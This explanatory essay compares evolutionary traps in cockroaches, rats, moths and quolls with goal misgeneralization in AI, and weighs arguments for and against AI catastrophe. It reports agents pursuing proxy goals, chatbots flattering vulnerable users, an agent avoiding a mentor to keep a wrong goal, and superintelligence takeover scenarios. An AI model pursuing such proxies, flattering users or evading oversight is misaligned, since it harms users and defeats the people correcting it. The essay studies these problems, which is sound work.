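### Cockroaches that went off sugar

German cockroaches live only around people. In the 1980s pest controllers began to kill them with baits that mixed an insecticide with corn syrup, which contains glucose. Cockroaches normally eat glucose readily, but some baits stopped working within a few years. *Changes in the Peripheral Chemosensory System Drive Adaptive Shifts in Food Preferences* (Wada-Katsumata, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) describes a Florida population, sampled in 1989, that refused the baits because it refused glucose. These cockroaches had no metabolic resistance to the insecticide, so only their refusal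 protected them.

Glucose-averse cockroaches have a changed sense of taste. A cockroach's mouthparts carry tiny hairs, each with one nerve cell that responds to sweet substances and another that responds to bitter ones. Glucose normally activates only the sweet cell, but in glucose-averse cockroaches it also activates the bitter cell, and the sweet cell responds much more weakly. Injecting glucose into their bodies did them no harm, so they are avoiding its taste rather than an ill effect.

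A single major gene controls glucose aversion in cockroaches, and one copy of the averse version is enough to cause it. When researchers crossed averse cockroaches with ordinary ones, all the offspring rejected glucose. When they crossed those offspring with one another, 75 per cent of the next generation rejected it.

A trait inherited in this way can spread very fast. Suppose 1 per cent of the copies of the gene in a population cause glucose aversion. If cockroaches mate at random, about 2 per cent of them carry at least one such copy. If bait kills all the others, about half of the survivors' copies cause aversion, and about 75 per cent of their offspring will reject glucose. Real populations should change more slowly, because baits miss some cockroaches and those with only one such copy tolerate more glucose than those with two. Even so, in one experiment five days of glucose bait killed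 mainly ordinary cockroaches and left averse ones to replace them.

*Salivary Digestion Extends the Range of Sugar-Aversions in the German Cockroach* (Wada-Katsumata and Schal, 2021) reports that glucose aversion evolved independently in several populations. The aversion also protects cockroaches against some baits without glucose. Averse females began to drink maltose, a more complex sugar, but stopped within seconds because their saliva had broken some of it down into glucose. When the researchers added a substance that blocks the enzymes responsible, the females accepted a mixture of maltose and saliva again.

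Cockroaches with the new rule avoid glucose as if it were a sign of poison, which is a mistake wherever there is no bait. Wada-Katsumata and colleagues describe test populations that began with equal numbers of ordinary and averse cockroaches and ate harmless food containing glucose. The share of ordinary cockroaches rose over 12 months because more of the averse ones died and their young developed slowly. The aversion also disrupts courtship, because males offer a sugary secretion that probably tastes bitter to averse females. *Exploring and Mitigating Insecticide Resistance in Urban Pests with New Synergists* reports that the mix of sugars in the secretion has since changed in a way that restores mating. Meanwhile, bait manufacturers changed their recipes.

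Moths' responses to light and scent can evolve too. Altermatt and Ebert (2016) raised ermine moths from ten populations under the same conditions from the time they were young larvae. Moths from areas with long-standing light pollution flew to a light less often than moths from dark areas. This suggests that the difference is inherited, but it doesn't show whether the back-tilting reflex had weakened or the moths flew less.

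The smaller tea tortrix, a moth whose larvae damage tea plants, became resistant to mating disruption in Japan after growers used a single compound from its pheromone for years. So even a rule that males need to find mates can change when enough of them face the same false signal.

### Resistant rats still eat the bait

Many rats have evolved resistance to anticoagulants without becoming better at avoiding them. In *Biomarkers Potency to Monitor Non-target Fauna Poisoning by Anticoagulant Rodenticides*, Rached, Moriceau and colleagues (2020) explain how the poison and the resistance work. The liver needs vitamin K to activate four of the proteins that make blood clot. This reaction uses up the active form of the vitamin, and an enzyme called VKORC1 restores it. Anticoagulants block the enzyme, so working clotting proteins gradually run low and bleeding starts only after a delay. A change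 in just one of the enzyme's amino acids can make a rat highly resistant.

Klemann and colleagues looked for one such change, called Y139C, in rats from four livestock farms in Westphalia, in north-west Germany. It replaces the amino acid tyrosine with cysteine at position 139 of the enzyme. Of 183 rats, 78.8 per cent had it. Farmers in the region have had trouble controlling rats since the early 1970s, so the figure is a poor guide to how common resistance is elsewhere. It could also be slightly low, since most of the samples came from rats that had died during or after the poisoning.

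The same trial shows that these rats had not learned or evolved to refuse bait. The bait contained brodifacoum, which is potent enough to kill Y139C rats, and 52 of the 58 radio-collared rats died. Even if all six survivors were resistant, most of the resistant rats must have eaten a lethal dose.

Resistance protects a rat from certain poisons in any food. The cockroach's aversion to glucose protects it from any insecticide mixed with glucose, but fails when the manufacturer uses a different sugar. Rats may have evolved resistance instead of aversion partly because baits contain grain and other ordinary foods, and a rat that refused these would have less to eat.

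### Teaching quolls to avoid toads

Learning can correct a rule much faster than selection, but it isn't possible in many traps. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* divides learning into steps: an animal must perceive a cue, respond to it, experience the outcome and adjust its behaviour. In murky water, fathead minnows can't see new predators well enough to learn about them. A frog that lays its eggs in a pond and leaves never finds out that the pond dried up and the tadpoles died. An animal whose food has always varied in quality may treat a run of bad meals as normal variation and keep eating the same food.

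Learning can even create a trap. Gannets have learned to follow fishing boats and eat the discarded fish, which are poor food for their chicks. The adults get an easy meal every time, so they have little reason to stop.

Northern quolls, small marsupial predators in Australia, attack cane toads, which are poisonous. A quoll that attacks a large toad usually dies, so it has no chance to learn. A small toad contains less poison, and quolls that survive eating one then avoid large toads too.

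Conservationists have taught captive-raised quolls to avoid toads by feeding them small dead toads containing a drug that made them feel sick. After release, the trained quolls tended to survive longer than untrained ones. But the training only protected them from toads, and in a later release in Kakadu National Park, dingoes killed many of the trained quolls.

### What has to happen before a rule changes

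An animal can learn to correct a rule only if it survives its mistake, notices the harm and links the harm to the right cue. Selection can correct a rule without any animal noticing anything, provided that animals with an inherited difference that helps them escape leave more offspring than the rest. The table applies these conditions to the three main cases.

| Case | Does the animal survive the mistake? | Does it notice the harm in time? | Can it link the harm to the right cue? | Have inherited escapes spread? |
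|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insect at a lamp | Often | No sign of it | No sign of it | Probably, in ermine moths |
| Rat eating slow poison | Not after a lethal dose | Usually not | Sometimes, after a smaller dose | Yes, as resistance to the poison |
| Male moth at a glue trap | Rarely | No | He gets no second try | Not known for traps, but tea tortrix moths resist mating disruption |

An insect at a lamp most clearly fails to meet the condition of noticing its mistake. It may circle for minutes and then get away, but it gets no signal that the brightest direction was not "up". *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* also warns that animals may fail to learn about a cue that triggers a fixed response, and the back-tilting reflex looks like such a response.

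Rats that eat a potent slow poison and male moths that land in glue usually don't survive the mistake. Selection can't simply remove the male moth's attraction to the female's scent, because a male that ignored it would rarely find a mate.

### Training cases that separate the proxy from the goal

Training can correct an AI system's proxy goal only if pursuing the proxy sometimes lowers the score. Developers can arrange this by including training cases where the proxy and the intended goal lead to different actions. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines how many such cases are needed.

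Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and that a share α of the training levels separates the proxy from the goal. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most 1 point on each of these levels and nothing on the others:

average loss ≤ α × 1 + (1 − α) × 0 = α

Training rarely finds the best possible agent. If it can stop at any agent whose average score is within ε of the best, it can stop at one that pursues the proxy whenever α ≤ ε. For example, if 1 per cent of levels distinguish the two goals (α = 0.01) and training gets within 0.02 of the best score (ε = 0.02), it may never correct the proxy. A wrong goal can therefore survive training, though an agent might still learn the right one.

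The researchers tested this with a simulated mouse in three maze tasks. In one, the cheese was usually in one corner, much as in Langosco and colleagues' maze. With ordinary training on randomly chosen levels, agents kept pursuing the proxy in this task and in a keys-and-chests task until the proxy and the goal differed in about 10 per cent of levels. In the third task, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1 per cent was enough to correct them. A developer therefore can't assume that a few exceptions will correct every proxy.

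### Searching for the cases that matter

Rare failures hardly affect an average score, but a training method can look for them and practise on them. The methods in this study choose levels by regret, which is the gap between what the agent scored and what it could have scored:

regret = best possible score − agent's score

If the mouse runs to the corner in a level where the cheese is elsewhere, its regret is high. The method then gives it more levels like that one until it learns to go to the cheese. Choosing the levels with the lowest scores would work less well, because in some levels the mouse can't reach the cheese. Every agent scores zero there, so the regret is also zero and the mouse can't learn anything from them.

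The paper proves that an agent trained to keep its worst-case regret within ε of the minimum will also score within ε of the best on any mix of levels from the same set. This guarantee assumes a perfect search for high-regret levels, which real methods only approximate.

In the corner task, every method that searched for high regret produced agents that went to the cheese when only 1 per cent of levels separated it from the corner. The most advanced method also created new levels by making small changes to existing ones. It worked well in all three tasks even when only one level in 100,000 separated the proxy from the goal, but it relied on a separate program to calculate the best possible score for each level, and developers seldom have that help.

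Without that help, the method used the highest score the agent had achieved on a level as its estimate of the best possible score. In the keys-and-chests task, it did worse than ordinary training. Agents rarely got a high score by chance on levels with few chests, so the method underestimated how much better they could have done.

These search methods are much like a pest controller's search for a bait that rats will eat, except that the agent gets to try again after each failure, with a reward that favours the right response. That reward has to be correct in the unusual cases too, or the search will train the agent towards another wrong goal.

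Developers would also have a better idea of which situations to add if the kind of prediction that Brown and Young made for simple agents worked for larger systems.

### Agents that ask for help

Training will miss some situations however hard developers search for them. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on a clear work surface. If a vase is in the way, the robot can't know from its training whether breaking it would be good, bad or irrelevant. Plaut argues that the agent should recognise that the situation is unfamiliar and ask for help, or at least do something safe until help arrives.

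*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) tested whether letting agents ask for help improves their results in CoinRun, where they run past the coin once it has moved. It consistently did, but methods that relied on an agent's internal state did not get the agent to ask before it made a mistake.

Plaut reports a 2026 follow-up in which a mentor took over for the rest of the level once the agent asked for help. Several sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking at random at the start of a level. This may be because a small coin in a new place hardly changes what the agent sees. Two simple methods worked best. One asked when the agent gave no action a high probability, and the other asked with a fixed probability at every step.

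Giving the agent a chance of asking for help at every step works because an agent that misses the coin keeps playing, while one that finds it has finished. If the chance is 1 per cent per step, an agent that finishes in 20 steps has an 18 per cent chance of having asked, compared with 87 per cent for one still playing after 200 steps. Plaut points out that this method depends on the wrong goal being harmless, since running to the wall only wastes the agent's time. If the wall killed the agent, help would often come too late, just as illness comes too late to warn a rat that has eaten a slow poison. He describes all the methods as moderately successful at best.

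*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of test environments to encourage more work on this problem. The agents train without contact with an expert, then have to decide when to hand over control to one in a changed environment.

Language models can be cautious in a simpler way, by quitting a task. Plaut describes a 2025 experiment with 12 models on 144 tasks that required tools. Another language model scored each attempt for safety and helpfulness on scales from 0 to 3. Telling the models that they could quit raised safety by an average of 0.17 and lowered helpfulness by 0.01. More detailed instructions to quit if they couldn't rule out harm raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03.

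This is a large gain in safety for a small loss of helpfulness, but the experiment had no comparison in which the prompt only urged the models to be careful, so the option to quit may not have caused the improvement. The experiment also measured safety in general, not whether the models had learned a wrong goal.

Asking for help is especially useful when a mistake can't be undone. Suppose two actions look equally good to an agent, but one leads to a high reward forever and the other to none. The agent can't learn by trying both, because a wrong choice is permanent. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2026) prove that an agent can still learn safely if it can ask a mentor and apply what it learns to similar situations. Plaut explains that the agent's average shortfall compared with the mentor and the rate at which it asks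 for help both approach zero over time. The proof assumes that the agent can measure exactly how similar two situations are, which the CoinRun results suggest is very hard in practice.

An agent that already has a wrong goal might also avoid asking a mentor for help, because the mentor would stop it from pursuing that goal. Plaut accepts this and intends agents to ask for help during training, so that they stay uncertain about their objective and have a reason to find out more.

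### Testing before release

Developers can create the conditions for learning that the animals lacked. They can let a system fail harmlessly in a simulator and find out which cue it was following, then retrain it and test it again before release. Quoll trainers did something similar by replacing a deadly first meal with one that only caused nausea.

This works only for situations that the developers, or a search program they built, can produce. Plaut argues that no training can cover everything a system will meet in a varied world, and that new situations will arise after training ends. He also does not expect people to supervise every action as the number of systems grows.

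The search methods in the maze study didn't require researchers to specify the proxy, but most could use levels with the cheese away from the corner only if the researchers had included some. When training contained none, the method that altered levels still succeeded if it could move the cheese out of the corner. If it could change only the walls and the mouse's starting point, the cheese would stay in the corner, and an agent that always went there would pass every test.

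## The argument from animals to AI, premise by premise

The argument that leads from misfiring animals to dangerous AI has five premises:

1. Selection by results builds in cues that went along with good results, rather than any concern for the results themselves.
2. Many different inner rules would have produced the same good results in the past.
3. New settings pull the cue and the result apart.
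4. In the new setting, the system is still capable enough to do harm by following its cue.
5. AI training resembles natural selection in these respects.

The conclusion is that a trained AI system may skilfully pursue something its makers never intended. The weak form is only that this can happen, while the strong form is that it will happen by default and be disastrous once systems are powerful enough. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a blog post hostile to the argument, accepts the weak form but holds that evidence from evolution can't establish much more. Most of the dispute is therefore about the strong form.

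### Squirrels and red barns

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defend the strong form in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online material, argues from the example of squirrels. To store nuts as part of a plan, a squirrel would have to understand that winter was coming, that food would run short, and that it must survive until spring to mate. But squirrels had to get through winters long before any of them had a brain that could hold such ideas. Those with a slight urge to hide nuts survived a little more often, and over many generations the urge became a compulsion. A squirrel hoards because it wants to, and it may not know that hoarding gives it food later.

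Yudkowsky and Soares add that squirrels seem to lose more than 70 per cent of the nuts they hide, mostly by forgetting where they put them. This alone doesn't make hoarding a misfire, since the rest may be enough to keep the squirrel alive. Beavers, which they also discuss, are a better example. Beavers plug holes when they hear running water, and in experiments they ignored leaks they could see but not hear.

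They apply the same reasoning to gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, which repeatedly makes small changes to the numbers inside a network to improve its score. On their account, it builds in whatever mechanism most easily produces better behaviour at that moment. They suspect that chatbots flatter people, even users at risk of psychosis, because users approved of flattery in training and the system acquired something like a drive to flatter. The training data also fit two targets equally well, helping the user and getting the user to say it helped. They conclude that people who train AI systems are in the position of natural selection, not of an engineer who designs each part for a purpose.

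Another page of the online material explains why an AI might not pursue its training target, using the example of an AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI might learn to like moving its arm smoothly, getting approving looks or seeing bright colours, and it would most likely have a mixture of many such preferences. Any of these would lead it to paint the barn. If the AI became much cleverer, or gained more control over what it sees, the balance among its preferences could shift, and it might stop painting barns. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to end up pursuing something people would find pointless, with human extinction as a side effect.

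Their underlying claim is that any way of growing a mind, rather than designing it, will run into complications of some kind. They don't insist that AI systems will resemble squirrels in detail.

### Cues that went along with success

The moth and rat cases support the first premise, at least for natural selection. As far as anyone knows, neither moths nor rats have any idea of leaving offspring, although their rules about light, scent and food became common because ancestors that followed them left more offspring.

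Kaj Sotala, who has written at length about the evolution analogy, objects to the idea that evolution was selecting for fitness in the first place. He argues that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not what selection aims at. His example is a breeder who wants pale moths. Of 100 moths, 36 have two copies of a "light" gene variant, 48 have one light and one dark, and 16 have two dark. The breeder lets all of the first group breed, three-quarters of the second and half of the third:

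light copies passed on = 36 × 100 + 36 × 50 = 5,400

dark copies passed on = 36 × 50 + 8 × 100 = 2,600

This assumes that each breeding moth passes on 100 copies. There were initially 120 light copies and 80 dark ones, so the light variant's fitness is 5,400 / 120 = 45 and the dark variant's is 2,600 / 80 = 32.5. The breeder wanted pale moths, and these two figures show how strongly the breeding favoured paleness. It would be odd to say that the breeder was trying to increase the moths' fitness.

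Natural selection works in the same way, according to Sotala, except that the traits it favours keep changing. In England, pale peppered moths were better hidden from birds until factory soot darkened the cities. Dark moths were then better hidden until the air cleared. Humans were selected for wanting food, sex, children and much else, and they still want these things. Sotala takes this as weak evidence that AI systems, too, will keep the aims they were trained for, especially since developers can keep the target constant.

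But the lamp still harms the insect even if we accept Sotala's description. An insect that turns its back to the brightest thing in view is doing exactly what selection favoured, and near a lamp this makes it circle. In the CoinRun experiments, the agent that ran past the coin was also doing what it had done throughout training. It missed the coin whether we call that faithful to training or unfaithful to the designers' intention. Sotala accepts that old drives can have very different consequences in a new environment, so his argument doesn't refute the first premise, as long as "results" means the outcome that someone cares about. It is a stronger objection to the fifth premise, because a developer can keep the target fixed, which evolution never did.

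### Many rules for one history

Research on moths illustrates the second premise. A moth that holds a fixed angle to the moon can look much the same crossing a dark field as one that keeps its back to the sky. For about a century, biologists commonly explained moths' circling at lamps by the first rule, until Fabian and colleagues filmed insects near lamps and found that the second fitted better. Similarly, a rat that avoids a poison behaves identically to one that avoids the food containing it until someone puts the poison in a different food, as Rzóska did.

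These cases only illustrate the premise. Observers could not tell the rules apart, but that doesn't show that selection might just as easily have produced either one.

That matters for the red barn, where the argument is that, because many motives would get the barn painted, nobody can say which one the AI would have. This treats the motives as if they were all about equally likely. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue by Zack Davis between an optimist, Simplicia, and a pessimist, Doomimir, Simplicia replies that training strongly favours simple functions. A function here is the overall pattern of responses that a network computes. A great many settings of a network's internal numbers produce the same simple function, while a complicated function may require very precise settings, so training is much more likely to arrive at a simple one.

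A small calculation shows how far counting can mislead. Suppose that a rule which takes n binary digits to write down has a weight of 2⁻ⁿ before training, and that 1,001 rules fit the training data. One takes 10 digits and the other 1,000 take 30 digits each:

weight of the short rule = 2⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098

total weight of the long rules = 1,000 × 2⁻³⁰ ≈ 0.00000093

Counting every rule equally would give the short rule one chance in 1,001. Weighting the rules by simplicity makes it about a thousand times as likely as all the others together. Real networks don't follow this formula exactly, but they also favor simpler rules.

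Simplicia's example is modular arithmetic, which works like hours on a clock, so 9 plus 5 is 2. Researchers trained a network on such sums, looked inside it and found that it had learned a real method for doing them. Even Doomimir agrees that the shortest program that gets every sum correct up to a googol (1 followed by 100 zeros) would probably be correct beyond it too.

So simplicity often leads to the intended rule, but can also lead to a proxy. Moving right is probably a simpler rule than finding the coin, and always choosing option A is certainly simpler than doing the maths. Animals' rules of thumb are simple too. A bias towards simple functions therefore makes the outcome of training easier to predict, but not necessarily safe. Safety depends on whether the simplest rule that fits the training data is the one the developers want, which they can influence by choosing the data.

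Simplicia thinks developers can greatly influence which goals an AI learns. Evolution gave almost no guidance beyond which genes spread, so any drives that happened to work were good enough. Developers can specify the desired output for billions of inputs, which leaves far less room for strange solutions.

Doomimir answers that even billions of examples may not specify goals precisely enough. If a future that people could survive requires getting 100 bits about goals right, a random guess has one chance in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, and he expects current methods to supply only a few of those bits. But nobody has measured how many bits are needed, and the tiny probability comes from treating all possible goals as equally likely, an assumption disputed in the simplicity argument. Simplicia also suspects that less precision is needed. She suggests that if someone could reconstruct a plausible version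 of a lost Shakespeare play, it might not matter much that some of it was wrong.

### When cue and result come apart

The animal cases show that the third premise is sometimes true. Near a lamp, the brightest direction is no longer reliably up. A rat that eats slow poison can feel well after the meal even though it has been poisoned, and synthetic pheromone can make a trap smell like a female moth when no female is there.

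These cases cannot show how often animals' rules of thumb misfire. People tell these stories because the animals die, and a rat that eats something from a bin and feels fine the next day goes unmentioned. Rats thrive alongside people, as they did on Armour and Barnett's refuse tip and on the farm near Warsaw. Those rats presumably used the same rules about food that slow poison defeats. Their surroundings were full of things that no ancestral rat had met, and the rules mostly kept working until people looked for a poison that would get past them.

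Suppose people have introduced 1,000 new things into the surroundings of wild animals. A writer could find three striking misfires whether the animals' rules had failed in 500 of these cases or in five, so the three stories are almost no evidence of how often the rules fail. To estimate the rate, researchers would have to list new situations first and then record how the animals did in each. The papers that Robertson and colleagues reviewed can't be used to estimate it either, because they are papers about traps.

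Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic when he reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, makes a similar complaint about the evidence from AI. He observes that people worried about AI treat episodes such as the strange behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat the scarcity of such episodes as evidence that it is easy. Carlsmith allows that someone may use the bad cases merely to illustrate a view held on other grounds. But he thinks anyone who treats them as evidence should also count the cases where a system behaves well in an unfamiliar situation.

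The average rate of failure matters little if a single failure is bad enough. But this point depends on how much harm the failing system can do, so it is no longer an argument from animals.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely most on the case of people, where the facts are open to dispute. They ran an informal online poll in which a shady superbeing offers, for one dollar, to have a million children born next year who each carry one of the voter's chromosomes. They equate this with having 21,739 children, because a person has 46 chromosomes. But a child inherits only 23 from each parent, so the offer is equivalent to about 43,500 children. Of more than 1,500 people who answered, 48.9 per cent refused. At a price of 10,000 dollars, only 30 per cent accepted. Yudkowsky and Soares warn against taking the poll very seriously. The voters were largely Yudkowsky's followers on Twitter, and some may have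 distrusted the superbeing.

On the other side, Sotala cites a 2022 study in which only 22 per cent of those polled neither had nor wanted children. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that most people want there to be future people who resemble them, which is close to wanting their genes to spread. It also points out that selection favours the spread of inherited traits, not of DNA as a substance. If selection favoured more DNA molecules, we would expect animals to carry spare copies of their genome in every cell, which they generally don't.

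Both descriptions can be right. Most people want some children, and few want as many as possible. If an AI turned out the same way, it would still care to some extent about what its makers wanted, along with many other things. Whether that would be tolerable depends on what the other things are and how much power the AI has.

### Enough skill to do harm

The moth and rat cases do not bear on the fourth premise in the sense the argument needs. The insect at the lamp loses control of its flight. The poisoned rat and the trapped male moth keep their skills, but they harm only themselves. In these cases, the surroundings also changed while the animals stayed the same. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about systems that change their own surroundings and become more capable as they do so, and humans are the only precedent for that.

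One of Sotala's critics argues that humans are different because some of their drives leave the means open. Unlike the drive to breathe, which fixes the behaviour, curiosity, altruism and the fear of death specify almost nothing about what to do, so people work that out by reasoning. When the facts change, such drives can suddenly produce actions that nobody has taken before. People wiped out smallpox within a few generations of learning how it spread, without any new drive to eradicate diseases. An AI with open-ended drives might change its behaviour just as abruptly.

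Sotala accepts the smallpox example but draws the opposite lesson. Ancient people who heard a story about healers destroying a disease for ever would have understood the motive and probably cheered. Human behaviour changed enormously, but in a direction that earlier humans could have approved of. If AI systems extended their aims to new situations in this way, we might be pleased. This is a good answer to the claim that new abilities must produce alien behaviour, but smallpox is a favourable example because the people who chose it already approve of the outcome.

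Some writers expect AI systems to make a sudden leap in ability, a "sharp left turn", that their good behaviour won't survive. They point out that human abilities grew enormously within a tiny fraction of evolutionary time. Quintin Pope replies in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that this leap happened for reasons peculiar to evolution. Steven Byrnes mentions a possible reason in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. Early humans had no incentive to share ideas if nobody listened, or to listen if nobody had ideas to share, so a culture that stores knowledge was very slow to start. The programmers of an AI system don't face this problem, because the knowledge already exists in writing. The human leap is therefore poor evidence that an AI will improve very fast, though it still could.

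Carlsmith challenges the premise on different grounds. He grants that AI systems may have strange motives, but asks whether strange motives are enough for disaster. Image classifiers sort pictures in ways somewhat alien to us, since changes too small for a person to notice can fool them. They still recognise most ordinary pictures of cats, including ones unlike those they trained on. An AI's motives might be reliable in the same way.

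Carlsmith imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same honest behaviour in training. The two concepts must diverge somewhere, but the second AI is dangerous only if they diverge harmfully in a situation it actually meets. Two people can disagree about whether some far-fetched deception counts as a lie and still both be trustworthy in nearly all of life. Carlsmith argues that Yudkowsky and Soares mostly show that an AI's motives won't generalise perfectly, then treat this as if it meant catastrophe.

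His argument works best for motives that rule actions out. An AI that rejects dishonest actions has to sort actions into acceptable and unacceptable, and a few mistakes in borderline cases may do little damage. Mistakes are much more dangerous in an AI that tries to make the whole future as good as possible by some standard, because it searches for extremes, where a small error in the standard can matter most. Carlsmith compares this to the difference between recognising a cat and creating the most cat-like image possible. A similar search for an extreme, the biggest female, leads the male jewel beetle to the bottle.

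For this reason, Carlsmith wants developers to build systems that follow instructions safely, rather than systems that anyone would trust to run the world. He also thinks Yudkowsky and Soares give too little weight to what an AI can do. If an AI could take over the world with almost no effort or risk, even a slight wish for more resources would be a reason to do it. If takeover were difficult and likely to fail, the AI's reluctance to break rules or its aversion to failure might outweigh that wish.

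Carlsmith doesn't claim that this makes AI safe. People will want some systems to pursue long-term goals, such as making money over ten years, and such a system may find ways around its own prohibitions. If it won't lie, for example, it may look for a harmful plan that requires no lying. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on the strange motives of an AI smarter than people, and hopes that this won't be necessary for long. His argument gives reason to doubt that odd motives make disaster certain, but a serious risk remains.

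### Whether training resembles selection

No fact about moths or rats could establish the fifth premise, because it is partly a claim about how people train AI systems.

Pope argues that evolution is the wrong comparison for AI training because evolution never trains a brain. It selects genes, which set up a brain that learns for itself and has built-in rewards, such as pleasure at sweetness. The usual account of why people love ice cream is that evolution trained them on ancestral foods and their tastes then failed in a world with ice cream. Pope's explanation is that a person ate ice cream, found it rewarding and became more likely to eat it again. He does not count this as misgeneralisation, because the person learned to repeat what was rewarded. The modern person's brain also learned from modern experiences, rather than learning in the ancestral environment and then being moved to a new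 one. AI developers, unlike evolution, can choose what experiences a system learns from and attach a reward to each action.

Byrnes proposes an alternative analogy, with three parts:

| Humans | AI |
|---|---|
| The genome | The code that programmers write to train and run a system |
| Learning within a lifetime | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained system |

Evolution isn't in the table because programmers take its place. Byrnes expects people to design the learning method of a very capable AI themselves, much as the Wright brothers designed their plane using ideas from soaring birds. He expects very difficult problems with the system's goals whichever way people build it, and doesn't conclude that designing the learning method will make it safer.

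Today's neural networks fall between the two pictures. Programmers write the learning method, as Byrnes says, but gradient descent produces most of what goes on inside the trained network, and its makers only partly understand the result. In that respect, their position is still rather like the one Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* takes the same disanalogy further. Genes may be unable to specify a brain that will pursue an abstract goal as an adult, whatever happens to it while it grows up. If so, evolution's failure to produce such a brain is little evidence about whether developers can succeed by adjusting the network itself. Nobody is trying to give an AI the right goals merely by choosing its overall layout and a few settings, without controlling what it learns, which would be the nearest equivalent to evolution's task.

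Defenders of the evolution analogy have replied that language models also learn on two timescales, first over a long period of training and then within a single conversation, from what they read there. If we compare the conversation to a lifetime, training again resembles evolution. Training has something in common with both evolution and learning within a lifetime, so neither comparison is clearly the right one.

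If learning within a lifetime is the better model, the poisoned rat is more relevant to AI than the moth at the lamp. The moth's reflex evolved, whereas the rat judges a food partly by its own experience of eating it. This kind of learning can misfire too, as it does with slow poison. But the rat is wrong about the bait rather than about what to want, so its case supports a worry about false expectations more than one about wrong goals.

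The worry about goals doesn't depend on evolution either. In another thought experiment, an intelligent designer takes evolution's place and builds the human brain 100,000 years ago. She gives it a powerful ability to learn, an aversion to injury and a liking for sugar so that people will leave many descendants, and then she goes away. When she returns, people are drinking cola, exploring imaginary landscapes on screens and taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. The result surprises her, even though she had a sensible reason for every drive. However, her absence matters a great deal, because a designer who stayed could have noticed the first odd results and made changes.

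### Breeders, tigers and hens

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, prefers to compare AI training with animal breeding, because people deliberately shape the outcome in both cases. He would expect breeding humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction to produce both traits, at least across the range of behaviour that humans show today. If the cleverest of the friendly humans ran the programme carefully, he thinks it might keep working far beyond present human abilities.

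A MIRI staff member, speaking personally, answered with the example of the tiger. Selection made tigers hard for their prey to see, but because those animals have trouble telling orange from green, nothing penalised a bright orange coat that is conspicuous to us. Similarly, developers may get the behaviour they test for, along with traits they never thought to check. Breeders at least start from an animal they know fairly well, such as a dog or a cow, while a neural network could turn out in many more ways.

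But the tiger's coat does what selection favoured. Taken at face value, the example suggests that developers will get what they select for, plus some oddities that may not matter. The staff member's argument also depends on the claim that some unchecked trait will be dangerous, which the example can't establish.

But breeding has produced harmful surprises. In *The Standard Analogy*, Doomimir mentions experimenters who selected insects for small populations, hoping they would breed less, and got insects that ate larvae. Others selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop, and got aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay less. Simplicia answers that a careful breeder could have predicted this, since bullying is an easy way for a hen to outdo the others. Poisoned bait also had a side effect when it selected for German cockroaches that avoid glucose, because the aversion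 disrupted their courtship.

Simplicia also points out that nobody could breed a dog to speak English, whereas training has produced programs that write it fluently. Carlsmith adds that language models learn early what people mean by honesty or helpfulness, because their training starts with a vast amount of human writing. Evolution could not have made early humans care about genetic fitness as such, because none of them had the concept. Carlsmith notes that knowing what honesty is doesn't make a system honest, but training can at least build on a concept the system already has.

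### Direct evidence

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares the debate to estimating the casualties of a war. Most wars kill or injure fewer than a million people, which is a reasonable starting point for guessing the casualties of the next one. But it would be absurd to use it for a war already under way, when there are estimates from the war itself. In 2005, when there were no capable AI systems to study, an analogy with evolution may have been a fair part of a best guess. Now researchers can train systems and see what they do in new situations.

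A reader's comment under the same post restates the argument without mentioning evolution. If a process adjusts a complicated system until it scores well, nobody can tell from the score how the system achieves it, so nobody can confidently predict how it will behave in unfamiliar conditions without studying it further. The CoinRun agents and the language models that learned to choose option A directly support this claim for the systems that researchers tested. This version doesn't depend on the fifth premise, and the moths and rats now illustrate the problem instead of serving as evidence that AI has it.
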